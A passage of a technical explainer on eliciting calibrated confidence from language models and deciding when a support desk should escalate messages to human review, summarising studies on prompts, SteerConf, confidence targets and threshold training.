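> Give a confidence from 0 to 1. Write 0.7 if you expect 7 out of 10 labels like this one to be right.

This instruction tells the model what calibration is, but the model has no record of its past results on the desk's messages, so it can't look up which ones it gets right 7 times in 10. The most likely effect is a general shift in the confidence it reports.

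Another option is to describe conditions that anyone reading the message could check:

> Write 0.95 if the customer names both the order and the action they want. Write 0.7 if they describe a problem but don't ask for anything. Write 0.4 if two labels fit equally well.

This could change the ranking, provided the model makes more mistakes on messages in the lower levels. The numbers only label the levels, so the desk would have to replace them with the accuracy it observes at each level. The first two conditions describe only the message, so they would miss a careless mistake on an easy message.

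Scored examples combine a message, a label and a number:

> "Where is my parcel?" is delivery, 0.98. "I don't want this any more" is refund, 0.55, because the customer may want to cancel.

Examples can show the model which kinds of message cause trouble, but the model may also copy their numbers. Some of the clustering at 25 on Confidence Bench may likewise have come from copying a number in the prompt.

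Any change to these instructions can alter the confidence a model reports. Xia and colleagues separately reworded the part of the prompt that asks for the answer and the part that asks for the confidence. Average robustness was 0.986 when they reworded the request for the answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for the confidence, so the second change altered the reported confidence about six times as much. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust, especially when the prompt offered a choice of verbal expressions.

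### Listing other answers first

The model can also do some work before it scores its answer, for instance by naming the alternatives:

> List the three most likely labels, each with the probability that it is right. The probabilities must add up to 1.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate four options one at a time, the ratings added up to far more than 100%. Asking for all the probabilities together, with a fixed total, addresses this. A message that fits both "refund" and "cancellation" might get 0.5 and 0.4, while a clear request for a refund would keep a high number, so the ranking could improve.

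Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested this approach on eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The models answered 2,012 questions about medical images, 670 of them yes/no questions and the rest open-ended. The plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The five variants asked for step-by-step reasoning, three guesses with probabilities, a verbal phrase, or a score in a separate call, or warned of punishment for confident errors. None of them consistently improved calibration. (The study didn't include frequency scales, described levels or scored examples.)

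The results for three guesses on the open-ended questions show how much the effect depends on the model:

| | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, three guesses | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.414 | 0.492 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.363 | 0.420 | 0.710 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.321 | 0.295 | 0.702 | 0.533 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.421 | 0.393 | 0.543 | 0.621 |
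| InternVL3-8B | 0.353 | 0.140 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.407 | 0.353 | 0.656 | 0.579 |

Both measures improved for only two of these six models. InternVL3-8B improved a lot, but the same prompt made Qwen3-VL-8B worse on both measures. On the yes/no questions, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for four of the six models, which means their wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than their right ones. This may be because the prompt required three guesses when only two answers were possible. A desk should ask for no more candidates than it has plausible labels.

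Verbal phrases gave equally erratic results. Byun and colleagues converted phrases to chosen values, such as 0.90 for "highly likely" and 0.70 for "likely", whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their categories evenly between 0 and 1. The calibration of a verbal scale therefore depends partly on the numbers researchers assign to it. On yes/no questions, phrases raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC from 0.600 to 0.701 but lowered InternVL3-8B's from 0.522 to 0.442, and InternVL3-8B's ECE rose from 0.169 to 0.531.

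### Looking for reasons the answer may be wrong

Instead of other answers, the prompt can ask for flaws in the one the model has given:

> Before you give a confidence, write down the strongest reason why this label might be wrong.

The best test of this idea on frontier models comes from programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult software tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each proposed code change and estimated the probability that it was correct. In another version, the prompt told this reviewer to search for bugs before estimating.

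In one task, the proposed fix was wrong. It added one line meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The standard reviewer found this plausible and gave the fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

Across all tasks, bug-hunting lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But the agents succeeded on only 22% to 35% of the tasks, and at such low rates almost anything that lowers the estimates improves calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed attempts.

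| | Success rate | Average standard estimate | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | AUROC, standard | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction had roughly the same effect as subtracting 0.1 had on desk B. Recalibrating the standard reviewer's estimates, without any bug-hunting, reduced ECE to 0.01. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, as a desk would want, but neither difference was statistically significant with 100 tasks. Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

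Asking the model to look for flaws is safer than telling it that it has made a mistake. *Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged models on answers they had already given. Gemini 3 Pro was very stable, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction, even though its stated confidence was somewhat related to correctness. If the prompt lets the model revise its label after looking for flaws, the desk should check whether the revisions lower accuracy.

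### Scoring in a separate turn

The desk can get a label in one call and a score for it in another:

> Here is a customer message. Someone has proposed the label "refund". How likely is it that the label is right? Give a number from 0 to 1.

This is worth trying because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are biased towards answers in their own turn. Removing the bias lowers the confidence scores, but it improves how they rank answers only if the bias is larger on wrong answers.

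Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviewer was separate from the agent that wrote the code, but its estimates were still 34 to 55 points too high on average. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Reviewers were overconfident whichever model wrote the patch, so favouring their own work can't be the main reason.

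In the medical study, separate scoring raised AUROC on yes/no questions for two of the six Qwen and InternVL models and slightly lowered it for the other four. The clearest gain was for InternVL3-8B, from 0.522 to 0.688. On open-ended questions, ECE rose to between 0.74 and 0.91, though this probably has little to do with the scoring. The first call didn't specify an answer format, and the automatic judge seems to have rejected nearly all the answers, since InternVL3-8B got none right on one of the three sets.

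A related approach is to ask for the confidence estimate before the model answers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were overconfident with all three prompt-based methods it tested, and suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate before any attempt at the task, AUROC was higher than with the standard review for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro), but again none of the differences was significant. On the support desk, the equivalent would be to ask how hard a message is to label before asking for the label.

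### Urging caution

The simplest instruction tells the model to be less confident:

> Be very cautious, and keep your confidence low unless the message leaves no doubt about the label.

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how cautionary and encouraging prompts changed GPT-3.5's reported confidence on seven sets of questions. One prompt told the model that it was making important decisions and should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. This lowered average confidence by less than a point. Another prompt added that the model should be very cautious and give low confidence to almost all its answers, and average confidence fell by about 20 points. A mildly encouraging prompt, meant to raise confidence, lowered it slightly on all seven sets.

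The model seems to have lowered its numbers more because it was told to than because it reassessed its answers. Such an instruction can still improve the ranking of answers by confidence when the numbers are bunched at the top of the scale. On a set of object-counting questions, GPT-3.5 wrote 100% for answers that were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, it used a wider range of numbers, and the answers it still marked 100% were right about 90% of the time.

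Warnings don't reliably improve calibration in newer models. In the medical study, threatening punishment made ECE slightly worse than the plain prompt did in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six Qwen and InternVL models on yes/no and open-ended questions. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tried six prompts on models that handle both images and text. Role-play and requests for a confidence interval spread reported confidence over a wider range, but the models still reported high confidence on wrong answers.

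### SteerConf

Zhou and colleagues made use of the model's response to such wording. SteerConf asks each question five times, with prompts that range from very cautious through neutral to very confident, and collects an answer and a confidence from each call. It then calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five confidences, and the share a of calls that gave the most common answer. The combined confidence is

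c = μ × a × 1 / (1 + σ/μ).

The idea is that if the model is really sure, its confidence should stay about the same whichever way the prompt pushes.

Suppose the five prompts produce confidences of 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95 for a customer message, and four of the five calls label it "refund". Then μ is 0.84, σ is 0.124 and a is 0.8. The last factor is 0.87, so the combined confidence is 0.84 × 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 0.59. If all five calls had chosen "refund", the combined confidence would have been 0.73.

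Since a and the last factor can't exceed 1, the combined confidence can't exceed the mean. Part of SteerConf's effect is therefore to lower confidence, which helps an overconfident model but can hurt a well-calibrated one. On grade-school maths, SteerConf raised the ECE of Llama 3 with step-by-step reasoning from 0.050 to 0.078. To reach the support desk's threshold of 0.90, a message would need the same label from all five calls and a mean of at least 0.90, even though one of the prompts asks for low numbers.

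With step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf lowered GPT-4's average ECE over the seven sets from 0.107 to 0.072 and raised its average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811. But it used five calls where the plain prompt used one, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of repetition. Zhou and colleagues also ran the plain prompt five times on five of the sets, which helps to separate the two.

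| | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one call | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Plain prompt, five calls | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| SteerConf, five calls | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.075 | 0.745 |

For GPT-3.5, repetition alone accounts for 0.166 of the 0.190 gain in AUROC. For Llama 3, it accounts for about half the gain and slightly worsens ECE. The rest comes from the steering prompts and the formula together, whose effects can't be separated because the five plain calls used a different rule for combining the results. The figures are somewhat rough, since the paper gives the ECE for GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt on the maths questions as 0.101 in one place and 0.203 in another.

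SteerConf chooses the final answer from the five according to where the combined confidence falls between the lowest and highest stated values. Over the seven sets, this rule reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 66.8% with almost the same ECE (0.129 rather than 0.126), so a desk would do better with the majority vote.

One call with reasoning may reduce calibration error more than five calls without it. Without reasoning, GPT-4's ECE was 0.233 with the plain prompt and 0.162 with SteerConf. Adding reasoning to the plain prompt lowered it to 0.107. Reasoning probably helped mostly by increasing accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without lowering confidence. GPT-4's AUROC with reasoning was still below 0.70 on four of the seven datasets.

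Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, object that SteerConf uses stated confidence as a proxy for correctness and that nobody has shown that it transfers to new benchmarks. The second objection is less serious because SteerConf needs no training. However, its experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, and newer models may respond differently to its five prompts.

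The medical study also suggests that repetition is the more dependable way to improve calibration. Byun and colleagues asked each question 20 times without requesting a confidence and used the share of calls that gave the most common answer. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average calibration error on open-ended questions, computed over groups with equal numbers of answers, was 0.29 with this method and 0.42 with the plain confidence prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B was an exception: its stated confidence was better calibrated than its agreement score. Repetition also took more computation. On open-ended questions, the 20 short replies totaled about 144 tokens, compared with 40 for one answer with a stated confidence, and every call had to process the image again.

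### Testing an instruction on the desk

A reporting instruction is most worth trying when the numbers are bunched at one or two values, because a prompt that separates tied messages can improve the ranking. It is also worth trying when the model makes mistakes it could notice on a second look, such as overlooking that a customer has already received a refund. If the numbers are too high but already rank the messages well, recalibration takes fewer resources and is more effective. In the medical study, recalibration reduced the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to about 0.04 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, while the three-guess prompt reduced it only to 0.356.

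To test an instruction, the desk can run the old and new prompts on the same checked messages. It should compare accuracy first, since a prompt that changes the labels may add errors that outweigh any improvement in confidence. It can then repeat Kaddour and colleagues' comparison, which needs only the average fall in confidence on right labels and on wrong ones. If the two falls are about equal, the instruction has lowered confidence overall without widening the gap between right and wrong labels.

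If confidence drops more for wrong labels than for correct ones, the desk should next compare the prompts' daily costs. It should choose the best threshold for each prompt on half of the messages and calculate the cost on the other half, including the price of any extra calls or longer replies. One hundred messages are too few. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's standard AUROC of 0.55 ran from 0.42 to 0.67, wide enough to hide most of the differences reported here. The number of errors matters as much as the number of messages. If the model is right 80% of the time, the desk needs 500 checked messages to get 100 errors.

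Running the old prompt twice shows how much the numbers vary by chance. After choosing a prompt and a threshold, the desk should keep the wording fixed and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

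## Instructions that state a cost or a threshold

Under the instructions in the previous section, the model reports a number and the desk's software compares it with a threshold. A prompt can instead give the model the threshold, or the costs used to set it, and let the model choose whether to label the message or escalate it.

### Confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a confidence target t to each benchmark question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They argue that developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

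If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is above t, negative when p is below t, and zero when they are equal, so answering pays exactly above the target. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, while one with an 85% chance has an expected score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula makes it 3.)

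The support desk's prices lead to the same penalty. Compared with a review, a right automatic action saves $4 and a wrong one loses an extra $36, which is nine times as much. A prompt for the desk might therefore read:

> Give a label only if you are more than 90% sure of it. A right label scores 1 point, a wrong label loses 9 points, and "escalate" scores 0.

A penalty of 9 and a cost ratio of 10 both mean a threshold of 0.9. The penalty is easy to miswrite as 10, because an error costs ten times as much as a review.

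A benchmark grader actually deducts the nine points, but on the desk the penalty is only text in the prompt. The instruction works only if the model has a usable estimate of its own accuracy and compares it with the target. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models do this.

### When the prompt supplies the accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the comparison separately by giving the models an accuracy figure. Eight models predicted outcomes from records of real human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each prompt included a hint, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model first made its prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

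At first the prompts mentioned no costs. Every model escalated less often when the hint gave a higher accuracy, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and used it to estimate the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so their fitted escalation rates stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy.

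An implicit threshold of 53% suits errors that cost about twice as much as a review. On the support desk, GPT-5-mini would act on a message when it had a 60% chance of being right, even though acting has an expected cost of $16 and a review costs $4. Llama 4 Maverick's threshold would be about right for the desk, but only by luck. Neither a model's size nor its apparent estimate of its own accuracy predicts its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B escalated about as often without the hint as with a hint of 97%, so its estimate of its own accuracy seems to have been very high, yet it was one of the two most cautious models.

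The subject of a question can also matter more than the accuracy. On a fifth set of questions, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, six models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference for most of the models.

The researchers then added the sentence "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating" to the second turn. The right threshold is now 75%, so they counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy in the hint was below 75% or acted when it was above.

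| Correct escalation decisions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, minimal or no reasoning | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Cost stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Stating the cost alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B improved much only when the prompt stated the cost and the model also reasoned more. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. The figures for more reasoning are less precise because they come from 50 scenarios per condition, while the others come from 250. Even in the best case, about one decision in eight was wrong, although the prompt contained both numbers the model needed.

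DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed nearly all of these errors by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions. The solutions show how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 70% and the cost ratio is 4, the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in almost every case at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and also on the film ratings, which the training data did not include.

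Without the hint, the model was right only about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4 the made-up figure matters much more, and only 48% to 68% of the decisions were correct. The training had taught the model only the multiplication, which a line of code can do. A desk still needs the model to estimate its own accuracy, because the desk can't write code for that.

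### When the model must use its own confidence

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer but not the confidence threshold for answering. Their test, RiskEval, gave ten models three sets of questions: very hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The prompt told the model to act as a careful expert taking a test and to report its confidence. It offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. The penalties went up to 100, for which the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.99.

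The penalty for a wrong answer hardly affected how often the models abstained or the confidence they stated. On the harder questions, they still answered most of the time even when the penalty was 100 points. Telling them to abstain if their confidence wasn't high enough also changed very little.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' choices and applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence, as a desk's software would. The scores below are for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by 1 plus the penalty so that scores under different penalties could be compared.

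| | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Every model scored better when code outside the model applied the threshold, but on these questions most of the gain came from not answering. A model that never answered would have scored 0, better than every score in the table. GPT-5-nano came close to 0 because its confidence was seldom above the thresholds, which were all over 0.9, so the code must have withheld nearly all its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was more confident, and many of its wrong answers passed the thresholds.

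GPQA is a better test of whether stated confidence helps in deciding when to answer, because the models got many of its questions right. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5-mini scored 0.252 with its own decisions and 0.320 with the outside threshold, which is also better than never answering. With the high penalties alone, the threshold brought only three of the ten models above 0, and the best scored 0.007.

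The outside threshold lowered the score only for GPT-5-nano on the grade-school maths. The model got nearly all the problems right but stated an average confidence of 0.81, so the code threw away correct answers and the score fell from 0.434 to 0.425.

### Prompts that did change behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models do respond to a threshold. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and stated the threshold itself instead of a penalty. They told each model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without writing the number down. If the rating was above the threshold, the model was to give its answer. Otherwise it was to write "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

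As the threshold rose, GPT-4o abstained more often, and the answers it still gave were more accurate. The researchers had measured its confidence from recalibrated token probabilities before giving it the option to abstain, and this confidence strongly predicted which questions it would abstain on.

But GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions. According to the curve the researchers fitted to its choices, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was

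1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%, where a model following the instruction would answer. The switch from answering to abstaining was also gradual. With a stated threshold of 75%, the same curve implies that GPT-4o would abstain on about 72% of the questions where its confidence was 80%, although it should answer all of them. At the desk's threshold of 90%, it would escalate more than half of its messages even at full confidence.

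In an ideal model, the multiplier on confidence would be 1. It was 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen 80B and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly worked for Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%, and the researchers chose the one that made it abstain on every question at that threshold. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier phase. Their results therefore show that models can follow a threshold to some extent, but not that any given model will do so with any given prompt.

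In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used points, as Wang and colleagues did, but also rewarded abstention. In their main prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7. In the same prompt, they asked the model for its confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

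On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions with a plain prompt and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those answers wrong. It answered 76% when Zong and colleagues removed the points from the prompt, but only 25% when they instead removed the request to state its confidence. Asking for the model's confidence therefore seems to keep it from abstaining too often.

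The size of the penalty mattered very little here too. Raising it from 1 to 100 moves the correct threshold from 0.70 to 0.994, but GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its would-be errors with the lower penalty and 47% with the higher one. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share withheld to 78%. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model would have maximised its points by never answering, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

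### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini was tested in three of these studies. It did not respond to the penalty in RiskEval or I-CALM, but it responded to the reward for abstaining in I-CALM and to the stated cost ratio in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments.

The prompts differed in how much they left to the model. In RiskEval, the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty, estimate its confidence and compare the two while answering a hard question. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and listed the steps. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju supplied the accuracy and asked about escalation in a separate turn after the model's prediction. The prompts also offered different alternatives to answering. In RiskEval, the alternative was leaving a test question blank, which fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models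 have learned to guess on tests. In the other studies, it was turning to a person or a better-informed model, or taking an action that earned points.

Models also differ in how often they answer under the same instruction. When Zong and colleagues simply asked models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

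The task affects how visible the problem is. A model that always answers loses little on grade-school maths, where nearly every answer is right, but loses heavily on Humanity's Last Exam. Except for I-CALM's comparison of penalty and reward, these contrasts are between studies that differ in several ways, so they suggest causes but don't isolate them.

The findings of Wang and Kumaran and their colleagues are less contradictory than their papers' titles suggest. A model that applies a fixed threshold of its own can base its decisions on its confidence and still ignore the penalty. When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain without giving it a threshold, it behaved as if its threshold were about 77%. To show that confidence causes abstention, they also altered Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separates high from low confidence. Pushing the activity towards low confidence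 made Gemma abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it towards high confidence reduced this to 7%.

### Training a model to follow the target

If models ignore targets because their training never rewarded following them, training could fix the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues and varied the target from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but their model behaved much the same at every target.

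He and colleagues trace that failure to a step in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples and scores a group of responses. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

Suppose a group has six right answers and two wrong ones. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The advantage is 0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. The advantages are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between the two targets. Part of the difference remains only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer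 and an abstention, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division. In the example, a wrong answer now gets −1.5 at the lower target and −7.5 at the higher one. The penalty then grows without limit as t approaches 1, so questions with high targets come to dominate the training. To prevent that, they multiplied all the scores by a factor that shrinks from 1 to 1 − t during training. By the end, a right answer at t = 0.9 scores 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The ratio is still nine to one, so it is still best to abstain in the same cases.

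With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at a target of 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the higher target of 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target. A desk can raise the target to make the model abstain more often, but can't rely on even a model trained for this purpose to reach the target accuracy.

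He and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained by another method, RLCR, to report a calibrated confidence. Code compared the RLCR models' stated confidence with the target. The score rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones according to the target. Using code with the stated confidence scored higher for models with 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214), but the model's own decision scored higher for models with 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236).

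The larger models made about the same share of errors when they answered the same share of questions. At that size, much of the advantage of the model's own decision therefore probably came from better cut-off points, which a desk with checked answers could adjust. But the RLCR models wrote confidences to only one decimal place, so code couldn't separate answers between 0.8 and 0.9. The model trained on targets responded to changes in steps of 0.01.

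### Whether code or the model should apply the threshold

The main argument for using code is that it applies the threshold the desk sets. It always treats 0.92 as above 0.90, and it can use a separate threshold for each kind of error. A model's own threshold may be 53% or above 100%. Stating the costs might not change it, and wording that changes one model's threshold might not change another's.

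Having code make the decision also makes better use of checked messages. With a stated confidence for each of 500 checked messages, the desk can calculate the cost of every possible threshold from a single run. If the model makes the decision, each run shows the result for only one instruction. The desk gets only a label or an escalation, so it can't see whether the model was close to deciding the other way.

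But code that relies on the model's reported confidence can only be as good as that number, which might leave out information the model has. Zong and colleagues compared the two approaches while keeping the share of questions answered the same.

| | Questions answered | Wrong, code applies a threshold | Wrong, model decides with the I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% |
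| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% |

Applying the threshold in code worked better than the model's own decisions for GPT-5 mini and clearly worse for Llama. For Gemini, the difference is within the margin of error. The I-CALM prompt also changed the numbers the models stated, so part of the difference may come from the prompt's wording rather than from whether the model or the code made the decision.

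Kumaran and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge of this kind in Gemma's internal activity just before it answered. That activity distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for its token probabilities. It also contained no further information about correctness that helped predict when the model would abstain. So Gemma's decisions don't seem to have relied on better information about its errors. However, stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict abstention in all four models, and the two were only moderately correlated. A desk that sees only the stated number may therefore miss something that influences the model's decision.

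For most desks, the evidence favours asking the model for a number and applying the threshold in code. The model can still have a separate way to request human review, for example when a message makes no sense. If these requests can only add reviews, a model that makes too few of them can't cause the software to skip a review that the threshold requires. A model that makes too many can still raise the cost of reviewing, so the desk should check how many of the extra reviews find a wrong label.

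The desk should also leave the threshold out of the prompt when code applies it. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the prompt contained a threshold, GPT-4o's token probabilities shifted to reflect the decision as well as the model's original confidence. Software that compared those probabilities with 0.90 would in effect apply the threshold twice. In RiskEval, stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so mentioning the penalty when asking for stated confidence would probably do less harm, but also little good.

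## Routing by task category, including always escalating safety matters

A confidence threshold still depends on the number the model reports, and some messages need human review however high that number is. Suppose a customer tells the support desk that a heater burned her hand and she wants her money back. The model labels the message "refund" with a confidence of 0.98, and the software refunds her and closes the case. The label is arguably right, but nobody has asked about the burn or checked the other heaters in the warehouse. A category rule avoids this by sending every report of injury or self-harm to a person, whatever the label and confidence.

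### The case for always escalating

If mishandling such a message costs $20,000 on average, including compensation, legal fees and further injuries, and a review still costs $4, the threshold formula gives 1 − 4/20,000 = 0.9998. The software should therefore handle the message only if its chance of mishandling it is below 1 in 5,000.

A confidence field with two decimal places has only one value above that threshold, 1.00. The next value down, 0.99, would mean an expected cost of $200 even if it were perfectly calibrated. Models also report confidence near the top of the scale too often, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Sánchez's document test.

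The desk could ignore the stated confidence and test whether its software handles safety messages well enough. The rule of three gives the number of test cases it would need. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have never seen a complication and might conclude that it doesn't happen. If the complication hasn't occurred in n operations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n.

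The 3 comes from a short calculation. If the software mishandles a share q of safety messages, the chance that it handles n of them without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

The desk needs q to be at most 0.0002, and to show this the software must handle about 15,000 labelled safety messages without an error. If ten arrive each day, collecting them takes a little over four years. One error raises the requirement to about 23,700. Software that makes one error in 10,000 messages, half the allowed rate, would still have only a 22% chance of handling 15,000 without an error. The count must restart whenever the model or prompt changes.

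Always escalating costs the desk $40 a day, or $60,000 over those four years, which is as much as three mishandled messages cost. Labelling the 15,000 test cases at $4 each also costs $60,000, so testing saves the desk no money until the test is over.

### The cost estimate and the reviewer

The $20,000 is a guess, because serious cases are rare and their costs vary widely, but the rule hardly depends on it. If the software would mishandle one safety message in five, reviewing them all saves money as long as a mishandled message costs more than $20. The number of test cases needed falls in proportion to that cost, but at $2,000 the desk would still need 1,500, or five months of safety messages.

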